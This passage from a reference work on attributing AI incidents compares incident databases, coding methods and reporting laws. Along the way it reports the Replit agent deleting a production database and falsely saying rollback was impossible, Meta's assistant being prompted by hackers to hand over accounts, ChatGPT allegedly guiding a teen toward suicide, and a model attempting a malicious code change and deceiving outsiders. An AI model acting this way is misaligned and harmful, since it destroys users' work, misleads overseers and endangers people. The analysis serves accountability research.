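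This is a sensible filter, but it removes the whole AI system at once. In the clinic example, the 38 patients would have kept their appointments if there had been no assistant, so the event passes. It would pass whether the fault lay in the model's training, the manager's bulk permission or both, because removing the assistant removes both factors. To separate the developer's part from the clinic's, an investigator has to remove one factor and keep the rest, as in the re-run tests.

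The Amazon outage is similar. Amazon blamed its engineers' access settings, while the newspaper's sources emphasised Kiro's decision. Neither side denied the other's facts, and the event passes the test on either account. A record can therefore be accurate even when the parties it names disagree about who was at fault.

Sometimes nobody can answer the question. Raine's parents and OpenAI are in court over whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, but the database lists the death. Editors can only apply the test to what their sources allege, which fits the definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event". Inclusion means that a source made a plausible causal claim, but it is not further evidence for that claim.

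The words "in substantially the same way" also leave room for judgement. If the Binance thieves could have reached the same computers without the company's AI tool, they would still have stolen the money, though by another route. An editor might leave the theft out if they described the harm as the loss of $6.3 billion, but would include it if they described the harm as a theft through an AI tool.

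Atherton and McGregor warn editors that an "implicated" system need not be solely responsible or technically defective, and they tell researchers that an incident title is "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation".

### Sources, blanks and disputed facts

For a new record's main source, editors prefer a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company disclosure. Independent reporting with clear sourcing comes next, followed by specialised or local reports with facts unavailable elsewhere. A first-hand social media post is the last resort. Between sources of similar quality, editors prefer the earliest one without a paywall. The guide cautions that a primary document can be authoritative about what an institution did and still protect it from responsibility.

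Older records can fall well short of this order. The Raine record has eight reports, of which seven are press items and one is a statement by OpenAI. Two of the press items appear to be the same BBC article at different addresses. The record does not include the complaint by Raine's parents, which is the source of many of the quoted chats. The Replit record, *Incident 1152*, has five press articles. These seem to depend largely on Jason Lemkin's posts and the chief executive's reply, so an investigator should not treat them as five independent sources.

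The ban on guessing an undisclosed developer is right, because a guess based on a chatbot's popularity would count the incident against that chatbot's developer, and the higher total would then look like evidence that its product was unusually dangerous. But editors are also not supposed to enter "Unknown", so a missing name can mean either that there was no separate developer or that nobody has disclosed one.

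Editors express disputes through their choice of words:

| State of the evidence | Wording in the record |
|---|---|
| A lawsuit or a source's claim | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | States the event directly and stays cautious about disputed causes |
| A court or regulator finds a violation | States the finding directly |
| A settlement without an admission | Still treats the wrongdoing as alleged |

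If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors have to revise the record and may reclassify or remove it. They also have to name the source of contested judgements, such as a detection tool's finding that a video is AI-generated.

The wording is much coarser than a confidence level because "reportedly" can introduce a claim from one anonymous source or one backed by a published transcript. In the Replit record, it introduces the deletion, which the company's chief executive had confirmed. The record's title ends with "Loss of Production Data", although Lemkin had reported that the rollback worked.

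### Goals, Methods and Failures

The database's most direct attempt to record causes is an optional set of labels, the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. Pittaras and McGregor developed it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) because outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed. The labels cover what the system was for (such as translation), how it worked (such as a particular kind of neural network) and what went wrong technically (such as training data that represented some groups poorly).

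An annotator starts with the goal, which news reports nearly always reveal. She retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal, checks which methods their records list, and uses expert knowledge to infer the likely method in the new case. She then uses incidents that share both the goal and the method to infer the likely failure. She attaches the passages that support each label and can add comments explaining her reasoning.

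Every label in the AI Incident Database's *GMF* is either "known" or "potential". A known failure "almost certainly" contributed to the incident, and a potential one "probably" did. Among the first 41 incidents, 51 percent of the labels were potential. Pittaras and McGregor call the two terms confidence modifiers, but the definitions express probability, so readers have to check the passages and comments to find out how good the evidence was.

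The procedure can also make a label more common simply because annotators have used it before. Suppose they have blamed poor training data for most translation errors. A new translation error with no technical details will probably get the same label, and the next annotator will see one more precedent. Anyone who later counts the labels may mistake the repetition for independent evidence.

The labels also don't identify the responsible party. The most common known failures are "generalization failure", where a system handled unfamiliar situations poorly, in 68 incidents, and "unsafe exposure or access", in 47. An access problem might come from a deployer's permission or a developer's default setting. The taxonomy doesn't suit deliberate misuse either, because a voice-cloning program used for fraud may be working as its makers intended.

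Few incidents in the database have GMF labels. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted them on 188 of more than 750 incidents, or about a quarter. If nobody has added more since, the share has fallen to about 11 percent as the database has grown. The Replit, Raine and Soelberg records have no GMF labels, only machine-made labels from another taxonomy, which list "AI" as the main cause in all three. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which presents a registry with compulsory fields on how agents fail, rates the AI Incident Database's information on this as partial because its causal labels are optional.

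### Who responds after an incident

Editors began tagging *responses* in 2023, hoping that developers and deployers would explain what had gone wrong, as software companies do when they disclose security flaws. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports and found tagged responses in only 48 incidents.

Only five of the 163 responses met the database's own definition, which required an official public response from the alleged developer or deployer. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch. Another was an incident report from the company behind a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. In all five, the organisations promised improvement but gave little technical detail about what had failed.

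The other tagged items were reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers, or remarks companies had made to journalists and regulators. Many of the companies' remarks shifted the blame. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor it to their practice. That may be a fair point, but an investigator would need the hospital's settings to check it.

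The likelihood of a response varied with who was involved:

| Developer and deployer | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with responses |
|---|---|---|
| Known, and the same organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

These shares imply that about 15 percent of the incidents with unknown parties had a tagged response, compared with about 4 percent of those where one known organisation held both roles. Richards and colleagues conclude that being able to identify the responsible party does not bring more accountability. The figures only weakly support this, because an unknown developer cannot issue a statement, so the tagged responses in those cases came from other people. About 80 percent of the cases with unknown parties involved deepfakes, some of which caused great public anger. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, 21 responses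 were added to the incident's record, including some from parents, police and politicians.

More importantly for attribution, they found no response from the large technology company when another business had built a product on its language model and the product caused an incident. Investigators most need the developer's account in these cases, to separate its contribution from the deployer's.

The 2026 guide defines a response as any concrete action taken because of the incident, whether by a company, a court, a regulator or a victim. This definition is closer than the old one to what editors had been tagging. In the Replit record, however, the item tagged as a response is a news article.

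### The editors' own difficulties

Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, describe several problems that rules can't fully solve. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the authorities introduced the algorithm's faulty parts, and the harm continued long after the accusations, as many children went into foster care. Other failures repeat so often that separate records become impractical, for example when a translation service makes the same offensive error for many users. Some harms have no obvious individual victim, for example when YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud to the people most inclined to believe in it.

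The fourth problem Paeth and colleagues describe, missing knowledge, bears directly on attribution. Some facts exist but are *unavailable* to outsiders, such as the configuration of a company's model. Others are *unattainable*, because someone has destroyed the logs or because the question is what would have happened otherwise. Causation can be unattainable, so Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report. They concede that the core editing method does not explicitly record such uncertainty. The 2026 guide partly addresses this with a brief note, in which editors can state that the model is unidentified and record who claims that AI was involved. But the note is optional and written as free text, so it is hard to search or compare across records.

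Editors can also record only what reaches them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the path into a database to a funnel, in which the first filter is whether somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure. Harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes may never be recognised, because no single applicant can see the pattern. Somebody therefore has to attribute a harm to AI, at least tentatively, before the database can record it.

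The totals also depend on what editors choose to research. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo prompted a search back through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 records added between May and July concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

### Built for learning, not for blame

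The database's stated purpose is to help people find past failures and avoid repeating them. Much of this criticism would be fair only if the database also claimed to settle who was at fault. Including a report does not mean endorsing its claims. If editors had to prove the cause before listing an incident, they would have to leave out Raine's death until a court ruled, and perhaps permanently. Sidhu and colleagues note that experts disagree on whether incident reports should support causal analysis or only identify cases that deserve investigation. The database works well for identifying such cases. For instance, an editor has linked the Replit record to a case from the same month in which Google's Gemini coding tool reportedly deleted a user's files.

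This defence works better against complaints about blame than against complaints about learning. An engineer who wants to avoid a loss like Lemkin's has to know its causes to decide whether to separate the databases, change the model or do both. Richards and colleagues accept that the incident database has fallen short of its original aim because news reports lack technical detail. They mention one exception, Carl Macrae's study of the Tempe crash, which was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Macrae, who could draw on official investigations, identified 24 sources of risk behind the crash.

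A page that shows a company's name above a count of incidents also looks like a league table, despite the editors' warnings in the guide against using it as one. Atherton and McGregor point out that a high count may reflect a broad range of products or past tagging habits, and that merging two entries can change a total without any new incident.

### The evidence in a typical record

The Replit record's five reports are close to the database's average of about four per incident. Sorted into the six evidence classes, a record of this kind usually contains the following:

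| Evidence class | What the record usually holds |
|---|---|
| System records | Excerpts quoted by journalists, without complete logs |
| Re-run tests | None |
| Design documents and permissions | Second-hand descriptions at most |
| Comparison with other models or deployments | Links to similar incidents, without rates or matched conditions |
| Statements by the parties and by the model | The bulk of the evidence, mostly through the press |
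| Findings made under legal powers | Present in some cases, such as court sanctions and investigated crashes |

Such a record can support at most low confidence about which party contributed and how. A record with an official finding attached can support higher confidence, but often about only one party. For example, a court order sanctioning a lawyer for filing invented citations is good evidence of the lawyer's part, but it may not name the developer of the AI tool. An investigator should grade each attached document separately and not count the record itself as another source, because its editors observed nothing beyond what their sources reported.

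## Other public databases and mandatory reports

Human editors write the AI Incident Database's records. Other public collections rely on volunteers or language models, and their entries on the same event can differ on who was involved and what the AI did. Some governments require companies to report incidents. Companies know far more about these incidents than any journalist, but few of the rules require them to explain the causes, and fewer still require the explanation to be made public.

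### Three more collections

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is crowdsourced. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan and colleagues (2025) analysed 202 of its privacy and ethics cases from 2023 and 2024 and traced many to poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law. They also found that developers and the organisations using AI rarely disclosed incidents, and they accept that causes known only inside a company are missing or under-represented in their data. Because outsiders can see that a school bought a bad product but usually can't see a flaw in a model's training, the study can't establish that organisational causes are the more common kind.

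The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Two OpenAI models then classify each event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (plausible harm) or neither. A third writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles, chosen by how prominent their outlets are. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

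The model writes the summary and labels once, when the entry goes online. The software adds new articles to the entry for four days, and any that appear later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label reports in the AI Incident Database by cause, risk and severity. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. All of them come from that database, so finding an incident in both places does not give an investigator a second source.

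| | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public submissions and curators' research | News articles, selected by software | Reports in the AI Incident Database |
| Parties | Developer and deployer fields | No fields; names appear in the summary | A list of alleged entities |
| Cause | Labels for the issues raised, such as privacy | A model's short explanation of how AI led to harm | Human or AI; intentional or not; before or after deployment |
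| Confidence | None | None | A rating for each incident's analysis |
| Revisions | Curators update entries by hand | Labels stay as first written | Labels can change when MIT reruns its software |

### A choice between "human" and "AI"

A language model assigns the tracker's causal labels, working from mostly second-hand reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method. For each incident, the model labels what caused the harm (a human, an AI or something else), whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. It also rates whether the reports held enough information and stores a short reason for each choice, so a reader who doubts a label can see where it came from.

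The first choice is too crude for attribution. Either label would leave out part of the explanation for the Amazon outage, as Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" did. The label "human" also doesn't distinguish among developers, deployers, users and attackers.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of the labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified 10 incidents, then settled their disagreements. Eight language models classified the same incidents. On the causal labels, every model matched the reviewers' settled answers more often than the reviewers had originally matched each other.

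This is a good result for software that sorts reports, but the comparison slightly favors the models. Settled answers contain fewer slips than one person's first attempt, so they are easier to match. More importantly, the reviewers were told to use only the reports, so the test measured how well a model reads a report. If a report is wrong about the cause, a model with a perfect score has repeated the same mistake as the reviewers.

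Labels can also change without any new evidence. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its own answers 94 percent of the time on average, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69 percent of the time. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, so anyone who cites one of these labels should give the date.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share of incidents attributed to humans rather than AI has risen every year since 2021, and that tools for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. People make deepfakes deliberately, so the growth in deepfake reports could explain much of that rise even if nothing had changed in how other AI systems fail.

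### One death, three entries

The AI Incident Database has one record of Adam Raine's death. The OECD monitor has at least three entries, because his parents' lawsuit, OpenAI's reply and a campaign for new laws each drew new coverage.

The OECD's first entry, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), is dated 27 August 2025 and attributes the causal claim to the lawsuit. The second, *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), is dated 25 November. Its summary includes OpenAI's denial, but the explanation below it states that ChatGPT's answers "directly contributed to the harm". In the third, *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), the summary itself presents as fact that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and failed to trigger its safety protocols, and it mentions neither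 the lawsuit's status nor OpenAI's denial.

Between August 2025 and April 2026, no court ruled on causation. The wording became more certain because each entry was written from scratch using a different set of articles. A reader who found only the third entry might think the question was settled.

The labels on individual articles vary too. The November entry includes a story that several regional Japanese newspapers ran under almost the same headline, probably from one news agency. According to the model's label for one newspaper's version, the AI's outputs "directly contributed" to the death. According to its label for another, the AI had "directly or indirectly led to harm", even if its role was contested. The model labelled a different Japanese report as not establishing causation. The entry also contains an unrelated article about retailers' Christmas advertising.

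OpenAI's models wrote these labels about a death for which OpenAI is being sued. This is a conflict of interest, but there is no sign here that it helped OpenAI, since the labels mostly treat the disputed claim as true.

The two databases also date the incident differently. The AI Incident Database's *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death* gives the date as 11 April 2025, the day Raine died. The OECD's first entry is dated 138 days later, when the lawsuit was in the news. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, so an investigator who relied on the OECD's date could re-run the conversations on the wrong model.

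Repeated entries also inflate totals. On 6 November 2025 the monitor gained two entries on what appear to be overlapping lawsuits against OpenAI. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) covers seven suits in California, and *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action* (2025) covers families in the United States and Canada. An entry count meant to measure how often ChatGPT harms people would therefore partly measure how often the lawsuits made news.

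### Was the Replit data lost for good?

The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) states that the agent's actions led to "permanent data loss". The entry is dated 19 July 2025, the day Jason Lemkin reported that he had recovered the data. The AI Incident Database notes that the agent wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible, which delayed recovery.

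The error matters for attribution because it changes what an investigator should ask. If the data had been permanently lost, the question would be why Replit kept no backup. But a rollback worked, so the better question is why the agent denied that a rollback was available.

The AI Incident Database identifies the parties less clearly. Replit is the only company in the record's developer and deployer fields, which also list "vibe coding platform", "AI agent systems" and "Enterprise AI systems", none of which can be responsible for anything. Listing them breaks the database's current editorial rules, so this appears to be an older entry that nobody has corrected.

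| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Raine: records | One | At least three |
| Raine: parties | OpenAI as developer and deployer | OpenAI, in the text only |
| Raine: cause | "Allegedly" and "reportedly" throughout | From an allegation to a stated fact |
| Replit: parties | Replit, plus products and general classes | Replit and Lemkin, in the text only |
| Replit: data | Recovery delayed | "Permanent data loss" |

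The database with human editors describes the cause of both incidents more carefully. The monitor has a wider reach because its software can follow news in many languages every day.

### Merging three databases

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into one set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. About two-thirds of them (6,129) appear only in the OECD monitor.

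Their software first joined records that shared a news article or a database number. It then compared similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other, using a language model to identify those that described the same incident. The model had to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a wrong merge does more damage than a missed one.

The OECD's three entries on Raine are 90 and 146 days apart. The second comparison could miss entries like these, so the total may include some incidents more than once. It also leaves out incidents that never reached the news or a database, and nobody knows how many there are.

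The databases' own party fields follow different definitions, so Allmendinger and colleagues instead had language models read the articles and identify each incident's provider and deployer as the EU's AI Act defines them. One of their examples, an attack that began in April 2026, shows why. Hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. The accounts they attacked included the former Obama White House account and the retailer Sephora's.

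The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues list Meta alone, as both provider and deployer, and their coding scheme has a separate field for misuse by outsiders. This is much better for attribution than a single column of deployers, which hides the difference between the hackers, who intended the harm, and Meta, which ran an assistant that strangers could prompt to hand over accounts.

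The scheme also distinguishes between parties that the articles name, parties that they describe without naming, and unknown parties. A blank field in the AI Incident Database doesn't show this distinction. The distinction matters most for deliberate misuse, because 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents in that category have no company or other organisation named as provider or deployer.

Legal definitions can also produce odd results. When Stanford researchers tested five companies' speech recognition systems and found far more errors for Black speakers, the researchers counted as the deployers, although they only exposed the problem. When Google's Gemini generated a message telling a student to die, the incident had no deployer, because the AI Act does not count private users as deployers. By the same reasoning, Raine's use of ChatGPT would probably have no deployer, but the AI Incident Database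 lists OpenAI as one. Each result is correct under its own rules, so an investigator has to know those rules before comparing who is listed.

### What agreement between coders proves

Two language models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a tenth of them. Allmendinger and colleagues measured how well the two agreed with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

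kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 90 percent of cases and would have agreed on 50 percent by guessing. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Over three runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. Providers are easier to identify because articles usually name the company behind a product. Identifying the deployer requires working out who was running the system at the time and whether that person was acting privately. A human also coded 100 incidents and agreed with Opus at 0.92 across all labels.

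These high scores measure agreement about what the articles say, which may be wrong. If five newspapers copied a press release that described a triage chatbot as a hospital's own when a supplier had built it, two careful coders would both list the hospital as the provider. Kappa would be perfect even though both coders were wrong. Adding a third coder would not fix the error, but it could be corrected by checking the supplier's contract.

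The coders also had instructions to use only the records and articles, and to count a harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported. These rules are sensible for a consistent dataset, but they mean that a disputed claim and a proven one can get the same label. Both coders are Anthropic models, which may share blind spots, and Anthropic is one of the private companies linked to the most incidents.

Coders find it harder to agree on why something went wrong. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same three databases to collect 1,331 incidents involving children. People labelled each incident with the failure most directly implicated. On a sample of 150, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale similar to kappa, the lowest value that conventionally supports even a tentative conclusion. Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failures provisional and make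 no causal claims.

Jiao and colleagues count only the main failure in each case, which can leave out other causes. In one case, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues recorded an unreliable system as the main failure. They also mention that nobody had to confirm the alert before police responded, but their counts don't include this. If a human check would have prevented the harm, the lack of one was a but-for cause that was probably easier to fix than the detector.

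### Public filings for investors

All of these databases depend on somebody outside the company noticing an incident. American securities law requires listed companies themselves to publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including those of their AI systems.

Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of their incidents to company filings made before and after each incident. The companies reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7 percent. In response to another 23, companies revised a risk warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. For half of the 1,901, neither filing mentioned even the type of risk involved.

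Meta's annual report of January 2026 warned about attacks on AI agents and errors in using them. Its next quarterly filing, made 13 days after the Instagram takeovers began, expanded the warning but did not mention the takeovers. Meta may not have known about them yet, and a few hundred stolen accounts might not matter to an investor in a company of its size, so the omission is not evidence that Meta broke the law.

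A risk warning would be little help to an investigator even if companies always updated it. It describes a kind of failure that could happen, but does not show which safeguard failed in a particular case or whether another party contributed.

### Crash reports

The most detailed public reports from companies are about cars. The US road-safety regulator's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies give details such as the vehicle's speed, the road conditions and a description of what happened, and the regulator publishes the data.

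For a crash like the one in Key Largo, such a report would show that Autopilot was on shortly before the impact, but not whether Autopilot had encouraged the driver to look away or whether the car should have warned him sooner. The order does not require a company to determine the cause, and submitting a report is not an admission of fault.

Companies can also ask the regulator to withhold the software version and the description as confidential business information. These are two of the details an investigator would most want, and a re-run test requires the version. Because a manufacturer and an operator may both report the same crash, there can be more reports than crashes.

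### The European Union's serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report *serious incidents* to national authorities. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report infrastructure disruptions within 2 days, deaths within 10 days and other serious incidents within 15 days.

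The duty to report depends partly on a causal judgement by the provider, which must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The company with the most to lose therefore makes the first attribution. It has limited time to do so, because the deadlines run from when it learns of the incident.

The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule helps anyone who wants to conduct re-run tests, since a company that quickly replaces a faulty model may destroy the best evidence of the fault.

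Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. The EU's code of practice for those models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, calls for the most detail about an incident's cause. Signatories agree to report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, which covers the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that led to those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This is close to the information that this reference's method needs to separate a developer's part from a deployer's.

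Allmendinger and colleagues point out that serious-incident reports under the Act go to the authorities, not the public, so an outside investigator may never learn that one exists.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems, so an investigator needs to check which date applies to the system. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025.

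### California, New York and the OECD's criteria

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident:

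- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

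The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it need not include a root-cause analysis. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

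The OECD has proposed a common set of 29 criteria that it hopes countries will use to describe AI incidents. The criteria are voluntary and create no duty to report. The OECD monitor already uses some of them, such as the country, the industry and the people affected. These make records easier to compare but don't show why an incident happened. The OECD also plans to accept direct submissions and add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would give the monitor better evidence about cause than news articles do.

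| | What companies must state about cause | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | General risks; a specific incident only if investors need to know | Yes |
| US crash reports | Whether the system was on, and what happened | Mostly; companies can ask to withhold key details |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood, followed by an investigation | No |
| EU code of practice | A root-cause analysis | No |
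| SB 53 | Nothing beyond a plain description | Only anonymised summaries |

No rule in the table makes a company both analyse the cause of an AI incident and publish the result.

### Would these laws have captured the cases?

Raine's death, the Replit deletion and the attack during the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 are among the best-known incidents in this reference. It is far from clear that any of them would have required a report under the new AI laws, even if those laws had applied at the time and place:

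| | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | A death is serious, but a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system; Article 55 might apply | No; one user's death fits none of the four kinds |
| Replit | No; a coding tool is not normally high-risk | No |
| AI Security Institute | Probably not; the institute found no resulting harm | Probably not; the model deceived outsiders, not its developer |

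In the third case, the attack caused no known harm because the project's maintainer refused Mythos 5's malicious change, and the EU's definition doesn't cover near misses. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because similar events may cause harm in the future.

The public databases have wider definitions. The AI Incident Database could record the attack as a near miss, the OECD could class it as a hazard, and AIAAIC includes events that only "potentially" cause harm. But an entry in any of them would add little to what the institute and Anthropic have published. The best evidence about this incident came from organisations that released it voluntarily.

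### Which source to use for which question

An investigator can still learn a good deal by using each source for what it does well. To see whether a similar failure has happened before, she could search the OECD monitor for recent news in many languages, then look for a more careful record in the AI Incident Database. She could find out who was involved from Allmendinger and colleagues' dataset, which includes a quotation to support each label. She would have to read the underlying documents to find the cause.

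| | Finding similar cases | Identifying the parties | Establishing the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC | Good | Fair | Poor |
| OECD monitor | Very good, but with duplicates | Poor | Poor; ignore "directly led to" |
| MIT tracker | Good for sorting the AI Incident Database | Poor | Poor |
| Allmendinger and colleagues' dataset | Very good | Good, if the articles are right | Poor |
| Securities filings | Poor | Good for the company that files | Poor |
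| US crash reports | Very good for cars | Good | Fair; they can show that a system was on |
| EU reports | Unavailable to the public | Potentially good for regulators | Potentially good for regulators |
| SB 53 reports | Unavailable until the summaries appear | Poor; the summaries are anonymous | Poor |

"Poor" in the last column means that the source alone supports at most low confidence about which party contributed to the incident and how. A crash report can support higher confidence when the regulator's investigators follow it up.
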